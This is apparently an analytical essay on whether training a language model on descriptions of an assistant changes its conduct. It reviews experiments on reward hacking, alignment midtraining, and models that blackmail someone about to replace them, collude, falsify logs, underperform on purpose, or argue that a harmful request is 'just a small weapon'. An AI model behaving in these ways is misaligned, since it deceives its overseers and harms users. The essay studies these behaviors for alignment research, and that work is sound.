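"The assistant declines harmful requests" is a generalization that allows exceptions, like "dogs have four legs", so a single lapse is weak evidence that it is false. A test should compare the description with the rate at which the model declines such requests, preferably measured separately for different situations, because a model might decline nearly all requests about weapons and few about fraud.

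Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measure conduct in this way. In their test of sycophancy, each situation is a subject from a standard multiple-choice exam, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They ask the model to predict its rates and calculate how well the predictions track the measured ones. Since the measured rates contain sampling error, they also estimate the score that a perfect predictor would get. Without that estimate, one couldn't tell whether a low score came from poor predictions or noisy measurements. If a model's true refusal rate is 30%, for example, the rate measured on a sample of 100 requests has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a five-point gap between the predicted and measured rates may be due to sampling error alone.

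They also ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general", a control that any test of self-description should include. In their experiments, the answers to this general question predicted a model's behavior about as well as the model's answers about itself. If a model's self-report changes along with its answer about agents in general, the report may contain no information specific to that model.

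### Fixing the contrary evidence

Smith's definition includes "a perception that not p". An experimenter can give a model something like this through training documents, transcripts in the conversation, or a record of its own measured behavior.

Training on contrary documents is the least useful way to present contrary evidence, because it would change the state whether that state is a record or a directive. The detective corrects his notebook when he learns better, and the shopper's wife can cross out butter and write margarine. If documents that say "the assistant complies" replace a description that said it declines, they may only have overwritten the earlier state.

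Putting transcripts in the conversation leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the experimenter can start again from the same copy. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models can still learn within a conversation. They are answering a version of the objection that a model with fixed parameters can't change its mind, which draws on Grace Helton's argument that a belief must be able to change in response to strong counter-evidence. During the conversation, the occurrent belief (the one active at the moment) changes, while the dispositional belief stored in the parameters stays the same. So if a model revises its description after reading transcripts and a fresh copy gives the old description again, this doesn't show that the state resisted the evidence, because the fresh copy hasn't seen any.

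Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues show in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model can take in a contrary claim during a conversation and act on it. They gave models questions alongside false answers, such as the claim that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York. They then measured how easily they could decode each candidate answer from the activations while the model reasoned. The false claims shifted the balance between the candidates, and artificially strengthening one candidate in the activations steered the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of trials. As a control, they also mentioned the wrong answer without asserting it, as in "New York is a city". A test with transcripts needs a similar control, such as transcripts of another assistant's lapses.

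The test also has to control for imitation. Models learn from examples in a conversation, so fifty transcripts of an assistant helping with harmful requests are both evidence about its conduct and examples of how to answer. If the model helps with the next request too, it may have copied the pattern. Copying pushes conduct away from the description, so it can hide a directive. The model may also take the transcripts as a complaint, which would push its conduct toward the description. Presenting the same evidence as a plain count, such as "the assistant helped in 41 of 50 cases", should reduce the copying, though the model may still take the count as a complaint.

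Training a model on its own record, which seems the best evidence of its conduct, creates what Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed-point problem. They finetuned models on their measured behavior and found that the finetuning changed the behavior, so a model could end up describing how it behaved before the finetuning. Let f(r) be the rate at which a model refuses after training on the statement that it refuses at rate r. The statement is true of the trained model only if f(r) = r. If a model refuses 60% of harmful requests and training on this figure raises the rate to 70%, the figure was correct before training but no longer is.

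The function f also distinguishes a record from a directive. If training on the statement leaves only a record, the model refuses at the same rate whatever rate the statement gives, so f is flat. If training leaves a perfectly effective directive, the model refuses at the rate the statement gives, so f(r) = r for every r. To show that the state is a directive, we need to train copies of one model on opposite descriptions and check whether each copy's conduct moves toward its own description. A change in conduct after training is not enough, because finetuning can disturb behavior in many other ways.

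### What the training loss compares

It may seem that training on true self-descriptions must at least give the model a record of its conduct. To see why it need not, consider what training minimizes. For a document made of tokens x₁ to x_T, the next-token loss is

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where θ stands for the model's parameters and p_θ for the probability it gives to a token after reading the ones before it. Researchers often leave some tokens out of the sum. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, count the document but not the fact they put in front of it. Training adjusts θ to make L smaller, which means giving higher probabilities to the words that the document actually contains.

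Suppose the document reads "The assistant declines harmful requests", and the model gives "declines" a probability of 0.2. With natural logarithms, that token adds 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds 0.11. The calculation never uses the model's own refusal rate. Two models that give this document the same probabilities have the same loss on it, even if one refuses 95% of harmful requests and the other 10%.

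More documents don't change this. If q is the distribution the documents come from, the average loss equals H(q) + KL(q ‖ p_θ). The first term, the entropy of q, depends only on the documents. The second measures how far the model's predictions are from q, and is zero when they match. A model could therefore reach the minimum loss on documents that describe it wrongly.

The same loss applies to a demonstration, but the text is now a request followed by a reply. The model draws on its probabilities for the reply when it answers such a request itself, so lowering the loss changes its conduct directly. The loss still compares a prediction with a text, however, and neither kind of training includes a term that compares the model's statements about itself with its conduct. Blandfort and Pawar similarly say that nothing in pretraining or preference tuning, which rewards the answers people prefer,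 rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies.

Training on a self-description thus fits the state to a text, which leaves open whether the state also tracks the model's conduct. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* draws a stronger conclusion about models in general. It examines a theory on which a state's content depends on what a selection process shaped the state to do. On that theory, it concludes, pretrained models represent which words occur together, and finetuning redirects them toward human beliefs as expressed in text. Herrmann and Levinstein would dispute the inference from the training goal to what the model represents. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise track facts because that helps it predict text.

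For Everest this reply is convincing. People measured the mountain and wrote down the result, so a model that fits their texts also roughly fits the facts about the mountain. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar causal chain in which cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. This chain is usually missing for synthetic documents about an assistant, because researchers can produce them before the trained model has done anything to observe. The documents would have been the same even if the model had later behaved in the opposite way. If the model's self-description still tracks its conduct, something other than the loss on those documents must connect the two.

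### Two measures and an invented example

The simplest design varies descriptions and demonstrations independently. The experimenter makes four copies of a model and trains each on documents that describe the assistant as either declining or complying, and on demonstrations that show it doing one or the other. Each copy then gets two tests, one that counts how often it refuses harmful requests and one that counts how often it says that it declines them. These results are invented:

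| What the copy learned from | Refuses | Says "I decline" |
|---|---|---|
| Describes declining, shows declining | 95% | 96% |
| Describes declining, shows complying | 30% | 40% |
| Describes complying, shows declining | 80% | 70% |
| Describes complying, shows complying | 10% | 8% |

The conduct effect is how far conduct differs between copies trained on opposite descriptions. To calculate it, we hold the demonstrations fixed, take the difference in refusals, and average over the two kinds of demonstration:

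½ [(95 − 80) + (30 − 10)] = ½ (15 + 20) = 17.5 points.

The report effect is how far the model's account of itself differs between copies trained on opposite demonstrations, holding the descriptions fixed:

½ [(96 − 40) + (70 − 8)] = ½ (56 + 62) = 59 points.

The gap between 59 and 17.5 doesn't show that the state is mostly a record, because the two numbers come from different treatments and one may have been stronger. In this example, descriptions change what the model says by only 29 points on average, while demonstrations change what it does by 67.5. Doubling the number of documents might produce a larger conduct effect from a state of the same kind. The order of training could also matter, if whatever comes last has more influence. A conduct effect close to zero would be most informative where the descriptions had clearly changed the reports, because we would then know that the model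 had learned them.

The match between the columns doesn't show the direction of fit either. In every row, the model's description of its conduct roughly matches what it does, but the shopper's list and the detective's list would also both match what the shopper bought if neither man made a mistake.

The second row corresponds to Anscombe's mismatch between the shopping list and the basket, because the documents describe the model as declining while the demonstrations train it to comply. If the description worked purely as a record, the copy would change its report to match its conduct and keep complying, refusing no more often than the 10% in the last row. If the description were a fully effective directive, the copy would keep saying that it declines, and would decline. The invented copy does some of each. Its report is 56 points lower than in the first row, so most of it has been corrected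 to match the conduct, but it also refuses 20 points more often than in the last row, so the description has changed some of the conduct. These averages could come from a single mixed state, or from a model that treats the description as a record in some situations and as a directive in others. Distinguishing the two would require the rates for separate situations.

### Why a report effect alone is weak evidence

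This reading of the second row assumes that the report fell because the conduct changed. But the demonstrations could have changed both separately, without the model basing its report on its conduct. Each demonstration shows the assistant agreeing to something, and training on thousands of them may make agreeable sentences more likely everywhere, including in answer to "Do you decline harmful requests?" Or the model may infer from the demonstrations that the Assistant is an obliging character, and then write both its replies and its descriptions of itself to fit that character.

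Goldstein and Levinstein mention Dennis Stampe's example of a barometer when they discuss what representation requires. A drop in air pressure lowers the reading and brings the storm, but the reading neither causes the storm nor results from it. Stampe's point is that the barometer can still represent the storm, and a model's report could be informative about its conduct in the same way. But Smith's test depends on how the report and the conduct are connected. If they only share a cause, the report will fail when something else changes the conduct, just as a barometer won't predict a storm that arrives without a change in pressure.

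So the experimenter needs another test. One option is to change the refusals without demonstrations, such as by intervening on the activations that produce them, and then ask the model what it does. Another is to show the model a count of its recent refusals, without training on it, and vary the count while the conduct stays the same. If the model's report changes with its conduct in the first experiment and with the count in the second, we have a reason besides the report's agreement with the demonstrations to think it is a record.

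## Testing whether conduct follows the description

If copies of a model are trained on opposite descriptions of its conduct, they should act differently if the training gives them a directive to follow, and alike if it gives them only a record. Researchers have run versions of this comparison since 2023, and the results depend a good deal on what they counted as acting.

### Early experiments

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answers every question in German, and another, Aardvark, answers with the international calling code of whichever country the user mentions. The training data contained no examples of either chatbot's replies. At test time, the model received a chatbot's name and an ordinary question in English, and had to write that chatbot's reply. The prompt for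 Pangolin didn't mention German.

When the training data repeated a single sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the model performed the right task in at most 6% of trials, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they used 300 paraphrases of each sentence instead, the figure rose to 17%, averaged over the seven tasks. Larger models performed the right task more often. With enough data, even the smallest model could recall the descriptions when asked, so the models could recall many descriptions that they didn't act on.

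The model does reply in German, but the prompt asked for Pangolin's reply, and an accurate record of Pangolin is enough to write one. Berglund and colleagues use an example for another purpose that illustrates the difference. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication, but he won't look for it until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. The model only had to represent whose reply it was writing, and could do so without representing itself as Pangolin.

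In a second experiment, what the model learned from the descriptions responded to evidence, as a record should. Two fictitious news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot, and for some of the chatbots the training data also included an unattributed description that agreed with one outlet. When these unattributed descriptions agreed with the same outlet at least three-quarters of the time, the model repeated that outlet's description of the remaining chatbots in at least 92% of cases. This test only required the model to recall the description, and early attempts to get a model to act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

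A third experiment added reinforcement learning. The researchers prompted a small model from Meta, under Pangolin's name, to write film reviews, and rewarded it with up to one point for a positive tone and ten points for writing in German. After 500 training steps, a model that had read about Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time. A second model, trained the same way but without the descriptions of Pangolin, never discovered the bonus. The descriptions had made the first model likely enough to write in German that it earned the bonus, and the reward then shaped its behavior from that point on. It came to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots.

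In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues came closer to the comparison we want by training copies of a model on opposite descriptions of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Reward hacking means getting a high score by gaming the way a task is graded instead of doing what the user wanted. One set of documents described Claude as never doing this, and the other described it as doing so whenever it can. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking, and both used its vocabulary about equally often.

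The researchers then gave the models tasks, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. Another model judged whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. The largest model hacked in 4.7% of tasks before it read any documents, in 9.1% after reading that Claude hacks, and in 3.5% after reading that it doesn't. The conduct effect, the difference between copies trained on opposite descriptions, is 5.6 percentage points. In another model, from the Haiku family, it was 4.3 points. Two smaller models each moved in only one of the expected directions. Every realistic kind of post-training that the researchers tried greatly weakened or eliminated the effects.

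These effects on conduct are small, but they go in the directions the descriptions would lead us to expect. The models' reasoning matched the descriptions less closely. Before each task, the model could write notes that it had been told nobody would monitor. In the largest model, the share of notes that reasoned about maximizing reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after documents in which Claude hacks, but it also rose, to 2.2%, after documents in which Claude doesn't. Hu and colleagues think the second rise occurred because some of those documents contained the argument that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, so both sets presented reward as important.

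### Documents about AIs in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found much larger differences. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the material about AI. One model got the ordinary data. For a second, they removed most discussion of AI, using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two got the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well (for one model) or badly (for the other). These documents ranged from research papers to film plots and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

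The 4,174 questions for testing the models were written with the help of another language model. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. One is aligned, meaning it respects the intentions of the people responsible for the AI. The other is misaligned but tempting, because it would help an AI with almost any goal. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the new system faithful to the developers' specification or make it loyal to the old system's values and hide this from evaluators.

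Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, blogs and podcasts about AI safety, and the training data included matching documents for them, about 2,800 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Small models often pick the first option, so the researchers asked each question in eight versions and reversed the order of the options in half of them.

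On the matched questions, the model with ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The figure was 51% for the model that had read about misaligned AIs and 9% for the one that had read about aligned AIs. On the textbook questions the three rates were 40%, 40% and 6%. Using the unrounded rates, we can calculate the conduct effect for each group of questions:

matched questions: 50.8 − 9.2 = 41.6 points

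textbook questions: 40.1 − 5.9 = 34.2 points

The documents about aligned AIs account for nearly all of this. The documents about misaligned AIs added about six points on the questions they matched and nothing on the others, perhaps because the model had already learned most of what they contained. Removing most discussion of AI from the ordinary data lowered the misaligned choices to 31% on the matched questions and 22% on the others, which suggests that the ordinary model had learned from web text to expect bad behavior from AIs.

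All the models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. With a system prompt that called the model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, the model that had read about misaligned AIs 21%, and the model that had read about aligned AIs 9%. The conduct effect, which is the difference between the two models that had read descriptions, had therefore shrunk to 20.9 − 9.3 = 11.6 points. The 25-point difference between the ordinary model and the model that had read about aligned AIs can help a developer decide whether to add such documents, but it compares a description with no description and so doesn't measure the conduct effect.

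Oddly, this last model did better than the ordinary one. Training on many documents about AIs behaving badly had apparently made its answers more aligned after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training.

### Is choosing a letter conduct?

A typical test prompt for the models without post-training tells the model that it is an artificial intelligence, describes a situation and two possible actions, labeled A and B, and asks for a single letter. Such a model only continues the text. It was trained on thousands of documents about what AIs do in such situations, and an accurate record of what they say would be enough to choose a letter. Tice and colleagues describe the questions as measuring how the model predicts that an AI assistant will behave.

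The 41.6 points may measure what the models learned from the documents to say about AIs, in which case they shouldn't count as a conduct effect. Similarly, a detective who had followed Anscombe's shopper for a year could answer multiple-choice questions about what the man will buy next week, and he would answer differently if he had been following someone else. The difference would show how much he had learned, even though he had not bought anything himself.

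One could object that a language model can only act by predicting. If it acts by writing whatever it expects the Assistant to write next, as Marks and colleagues suggest, then predicting the Assistant's choice is the same as making it. This objection has some force, but a question with two labeled options is an easier case than most. The decision is explicit, and the options are described in much the same language as the documents. A model working through a company's email has to notice the decision for itself and carry it out over many steps, while its training pulls it toward finishing the task. A state that determines which option the model picks but has no influence on what it does with the email would be a very weak directive.

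Other results from the same models add to the doubt. The researchers also added fiction about good AIs to the training data, including rewritten classic novels. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The fiction improved the scores much less than the main documents did, and the researchers say the primary reason may be that the main documents resemble the test questions. The textbook questions show that the models hadn't merely memorized an answer for each situation, but the same language model wrote both groups of questions, in the same format and on similar subjects. The 6.9-billion-parameter models weren't capable enough for more realistic tests.

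Hu and colleagues had the models they tested write the phone review, so this objection doesn't apply to their study. The effects on conduct were around 5 points, compared with 40 in the other study. Part of that gap comes from a low starting rate, since a model that hacks in only 4.7% of tasks can't improve by 40 points.

### The same documents in a more capable model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported how training on documents written by Tice and colleagues affected a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of the model after ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs. They trained the third on neither set.

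All three versions were then trained as reasoning models, using supervised examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and question answering, where a program can check the result. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents. The three versions did equally well on tests of science and programming, and they reasoned before answering in all later tests.

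The first group of tests used the same multiple-choice questions. The three versions ranked as expected, with the version given aligned documents doing best and the version given misaligned documents doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions also chose the aligned action far more often than those models had, which left less room for a difference.

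The second group consisted of seven tests in which the model answered in a chat. In one, it continued real conversations that the researchers had selected because models tended to deceive the user in them. In another, it had a chance to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. In a third, it could remove safety checks to make a system more efficient. The two versions with documents scored about the same on five tests. The version with aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the version with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both did at least as well as the version with no documents on all seven tests.

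The third group of tests gave the model tools and a task. Some, from the evaluation organization Apollo Research, measured how often it secretly broke rules or underperformed on purpose. Others set programming problems that were impossible as stated, so a model could pass only by cheating. The version with aligned documents scored best on the tests for colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, and worst on a test about checking long documents. Averaged over the whole group, the three versions didn't differ significantly. In both the chat and the agent tests, further reinforcement learning made more difference than the documents did.

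The documents had their clearest effect on multiple-choice questions and little or no effect on the chat and agent tests. We would expect this if the multiple-choice scores mostly measured prediction. But the chat and agent tests also differ from the documents in subject, which could explain the weaker effect instead. Blackmail, collusion and falsified logs are all close to the high-stakes dilemmas in the documents, and the aligned documents did seem to help on those three tests. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare the model's multiple-choice answers with its actions in the same situations.

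### When the content makes no difference

In the chat results, the documents changed conduct on some of the tests, but those about good AIs and those about bad AIs often changed it in the same direction. This is harder to reconcile with a directive than finding no effect would be.

If training on descriptions of honest AIs gives a model a directive to be honest, training on descriptions of deceptive AIs should give it a directive to deceive, and the two should move its conduct in opposite directions. An effect that is the same for both can't come from either directive. It must come from something the two sets of documents share, most plausibly their subject. After training on 340 million tokens about AIs in moral difficulties, a model may recognize more quickly when it is in one. OpenAI calls this salience and proposes that it helps the model learn good conduct from reinforcement learning.

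We can put the argument in numbers. Let M(a) be the rate of misaligned conduct after documents about aligned AIs, M(m) the rate after documents about misaligned AIs, and M(0) the rate with neither. Then

conduct effect = M(m) − M(a)

shared shift = ½ [M(m) + M(a)] − M(0)

If the documents leave directives, M(0) should lie between the other two rates and the conduct effect should be large. If only the subject matters, M(a) and M(m) should be equal and both should differ from M(0), so that there is a shared shift and no conduct effect. For the post-trained models of Tice and colleagues, the conduct effect was 11.6 points and the shared shift was

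½ (20.9 + 9.3) − 33.5 = −18.4 points.

The shared shift alone doesn't prove salience, because it also appears when one set of documents is more effective than the other. Before post-training, for example, it was −14.7 points even though the two sets had moved the answers in opposite directions. Better evidence of salience is that both rates lie on the same side of M(0), as they did in these models after post-training and in several of OpenAI's chat tests.

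Besides a directive, the argument rules out a besire that the assistant deceives people, since a besire is partly a desire and would push the model toward deceiving them. It also rules out a belief that the assistant deceives people combined with a desire to act as the assistant does, because the two together would have the same effect. The remaining possibility is a belief combined with some other desire. For example, one driver approaching a bend might have read that drivers usually slow down there, and another that drivers often skid there. Both slow down, because what they read reminded them of the bend and they already wanted to stay on the road. They learned different things, and neither took what they read as an instruction. A model with some tendency to behave well could similarly treat documents about misaligned AIs as a warning.

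The argument would fail if the model never took the documents to be about itself. One of the documents OpenAI used describes an AI called Astra, which monitors code written by another AI, called Quill, in a secure data center. At most, this document is about AIs in general. A model could learn from it what Astra does, as the amnesiac learns what Brad Pitt's doctor has ordered, without applying it to itself. No directive would then have formed, but the test would not show what a real self-description produces in a model.

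The evidence that the descriptions changed what the model says about itself is also mixed. Without that evidence, a conduct effect near zero means little. The multiple-choice scores still differed after reinforcement learning, so some effect of the documents had survived. But one of the seven chat tests was a set of 150 questions about the model's own goals, behavior and preferences, and the two versions with documents gave similarly aligned answers. The documents may have changed what the model expected of AIs in such stories without changing its account of itself.

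Using good and bad conduct as the opposites is also a problem, because other training, and perhaps much of the web, already favors one side and could easily outweigh a weak directive to misbehave. A fairer test would use two actions that nothing else in training favors. A separate OpenAI study took a step in this direction by using two ways of writing a loop in a program. Its documents claimed that the graders used in training reward one way, while a competing authority, such as a fictional European law, requires the other. The study tested whose preferences a model follows, but the design would also suit self-descriptions. One copy of the model could be trained on documents saying that the assistant writes loops the first way, and another on documents saying that it writes them the second way.

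### Better documents, earlier training, larger models

OpenAI considers its results preliminary and notes that it tried only one kind of document. Other studies, one of which came earlier, have at least partly tested the main suggestions for getting a larger effect.

One approach is to use different texts. Stories about imaginary AIs describe an assistant indirectly, while alternatives such as model spec midtraining use documents about the principles a particular assistant should follow. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution combined with stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% in a simulated workplace where it had a goal and was about to be shut down, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at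 harmlessness.

This is a large change in what the model does, and most of the objections to the OpenAI experiment don't apply to it. But the published comparisons don't include a copy trained on documents that give Claude the opposite character, so we can't calculate a conduct effect or say how much of the improvement is due to salience. The researchers did find that models that could recall more of the constitution blackmailed less. This suggests that the content matters, though training on more documents would probably improve both measures even if they were unrelated.

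Another suggestion is to introduce the documents earlier, to give them more time to shape the model. Tice and colleagues tried three schedules. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the matched questions, with the helpful, honest and harmless system prompt after post-training. Without synthetic documents, the rates were 44.7% before post-training and 33.5% after.

| When the model read the documents | Before: misaligned AIs | Before: aligned AIs | Conduct effect | After: misaligned AIs | After: aligned AIs | Conduct effect |
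|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 50.8 | 9.2 | 41.6 | 20.9 | 9.3 | 11.6 |
| In midtraining only | 67.2 | 6.0 | 61.2 | 42.3 | 13.8 | 28.5 |
| In an extra billion tokens at the end | 73.5 | 0.9 | 72.6 | 42.6 | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Later documents affected conduct more, both before and after post-training, even though the models on the two later schedules had read only about a tenth as many tokens of them. A developer who wants aligned answers loses nothing by starting early, since the aligned documents worked about as well on the first schedule as on the last. But on the two later schedules, the misaligned documents kept the rate above 33.5% after post-training, as a directive would. Both kinds of document lowered the rate only on the first schedule, so that strange result is not a general rule. It may even be due to chance, because pretraining was too expensive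 to repeat with different random seeds.

The last suggestion is to use a larger model, which is reasonable because Berglund and colleagues found that larger models were better at acting on descriptions. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. In one set of documents, dispatchers follow a charter that determines which crew is next in line and never mentions cost. In the other, they maximize profit. After midtraining each model on one of the sets, they trained it on 8,192 examples of assignments in which the crew next in line under the charter was also the most profitable choice.

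The researchers then gave the models assignments where following the charter meant passing over the more profitable crew. The largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after reading about dispatchers who did so. After reading about profit-seeking dispatchers, it chose the more profitable crew 92% of the time. It therefore followed the charter at most 8% of the time in that condition, which puts the effect on conduct at no less than 82 percentage points. Salience can't explain this effect, because the model was making assignments rather than answering questions about what dispatchers do, and the two sets of documents shifted its choices in opposite directions.

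The conditions were favorable, however, because the examples had taught the model the job and left open only the reason for each choice, and many of the documents contained worked cases of dispatchers applying the charter. To test the effect of description alone, Baines and colleagues looked at two clauses of the charter that never came up in the examples. With worked cases in the documents, the largest model followed these clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't been given documents about the charter. The figures for a 27-billion-parameter model were 37% and 26%. When they replaced the worked cases for these clauses with the same amount of plain description, both models improved less.

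Model size didn't make the effect robust either. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) to favor profit over the charter, the largest model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, it still recited the charter and said it preferred rules to profit about as often as before. At all three main model sizes, the mix of examples mattered more than the number of documents.

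In another version of the experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of examples and let the model reason before choosing a crew. The model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter that it could only have learned from the documents, and used them to narrow down the crews. It often chose the more profitable crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

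## Testing what a description adds to examples of conduct

In the dispatcher experiment, the training examples showed which crew to pick but not why, and the documents supplied the reason. An assistant's training can also include both, since developers can describe the character they want and give examples of its conduct. To determine the direction of fit, we need to ask what the description adds to the examples. It could give the model a belief about what the examples have in common, or a standing aim that the examples teach it to carry out.

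### The same examples after different documents

Li and colleagues designed model spec midtraining to combine a description of conduct with examples of it. In their simplest experiment, they wrote two sets of documents explaining an assistant's cheese preferences. One set attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other attributed them to a different value. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then trained both copies on identical demonstrations that favored cheeses common in America over European ones. When they tested the copies on matters other than cheese, each had adopted the value described in its documents.

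The demonstrations can't explain the difference, since both copies had the same ones. They also fit more than one generalization. Someone who always picks American cheese may be patriotic, thrifty or averse to strong flavors, and these motives would lead to different choices of car.

Both copies had demonstrations, so this comparison doesn't show what the documents would have done alone. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, tested documents and demonstrations separately. They invented three characters with two traits each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees, Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships, and Quanquer studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. They trained models on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text, and then on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of its traits, for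 example by naming the owl as a favorite animal.

The other trait didn't appear after the documents alone, or after the examples alone. After both, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. A model that had practiced only the rubber-duck style began urging users to let their friendships go. We can measure what the combination adds beyond its parts as

(both − examples only) − (documents only − neither).

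The last three rates were all about zero, so the combination accounts for the whole effect.

The examples had to match the character. After Hahm and colleagues trained the Acaciawl model to name the cat as its favorite animal, it never expressed a love of acacias. When they used the eagle instead, it expressed that love 9% of the time. But examples weren't necessary. System prompts that told a model to show the first trait, without mentioning the second, led it to show the second in 45% to 56% of answers. The same prompts had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

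### Agents with a chance to do harm

Li and colleagues also tested models as agents that could choose harmful actions. Using documents and demonstrations together reduced harmful choices from 68% to 5% in one comparison and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither alone reduced them nearly as much.

Kutasov and colleagues had similar trouble with demonstrations on Anthropic's production models. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a dilemma much like those in the test and didn't take the unethical option. Harmful conduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new replies with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to follow established rules and oppose deception. Training on these replies with the instructions removed brought the rate down to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it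 was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice instead of ignoring the temptation.

An assistant that does its task without mentioning the chance to blackmail someone could be honest, obedient, or unaware of the chance. A reply that includes the assistant's reasons rules out some of these explanations. The examples also don't need to show the conduct being tested. In another set of conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas in which the assistant had to act. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution. Without that step, the rate of harmful conduct was 19%.

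But these reasons are part of the demonstrations. A model that learns to write out ethical reasons before it acts has learned a new behavior, and may act better because of it without holding any belief about itself. The documents about the constitution are a clearer case of description. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of these documents and of the better demonstrations add up, but they don't give rates for all four combinations (with or without each), so we can't tell whether the documents also made the demonstrations more effective.

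### Rules with and without reasons

A description of an assistant can list its rules with or without explaining them. Li and colleagues compared the two and found that models given only the rules were more likely to reinterpret them to excuse harm. A rule against helping with "serious harm" leaves room to argue about what is serious, but less if the description also explains what the rule protects.

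Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules when later training rewards breaking them. They taught five rules to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, using documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning. One version of the rules came without reasons. A second presented them as binding because the model's constitution assigns them, and a third derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. The models learned these reasons. When asked why it had preferred an American company, the model trained on the second version cited its constitution, and the model trained on the third cited benefits to America.

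The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models taught the rules had reached 60% by then and had roughly caught up by step 120. The reasons made no consistent difference. A model taught all the rules except the one against harm showed about the same delay, so the delay didn't come from anything it had learned about how the assistant treats harmful requests.

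The rules did affect the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with rules argued that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers. Models with a value behind their rules argued this way about as often as the other models with rules.

This outcome fits neither half of Smith's test, because the model keeps both the description and its conduct by denying that the description covers the case. Anscombe's shopper would do the same if he came home with margarine and insisted that margarine is a kind of butter. He would not perceive that he had failed to buy butter, so we would learn nothing from his keeping the list. To classify the state, an experimenter would need requests that the model itself counts as seriously harmful.

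Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each set of rules, and their third version gives an odd reason for avoiding harm: America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A reason that concerned the victims might be harder to argue away. Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded the models for breaking the rules, which Li and colleagues didn't do. Reasons may help a model apply a rule but not help it keep following the rule when training rewards breaking it.

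### Describing conduct and showing it

The documents can also contain examples of conduct. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, compared documents that show conduct with documents that only describe it. They wanted to train a model on bad advice without making it behave badly in general. They added an invented word to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter model and trained the model on documents in which AIs behave badly in a special mode named by that word and normally outside it. They then trained the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice with the word in the system prompt, and tested it without the word.

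The model gave bad advice in 21% of the tests, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but no documents. On a range of other tests, it behaved badly 17% of the time, compared with 41%. Before the model saw the examples of bad advice, the documents had given it a way to interpret them, as behavior that belongs to the special mode and isn't typical of the AI.

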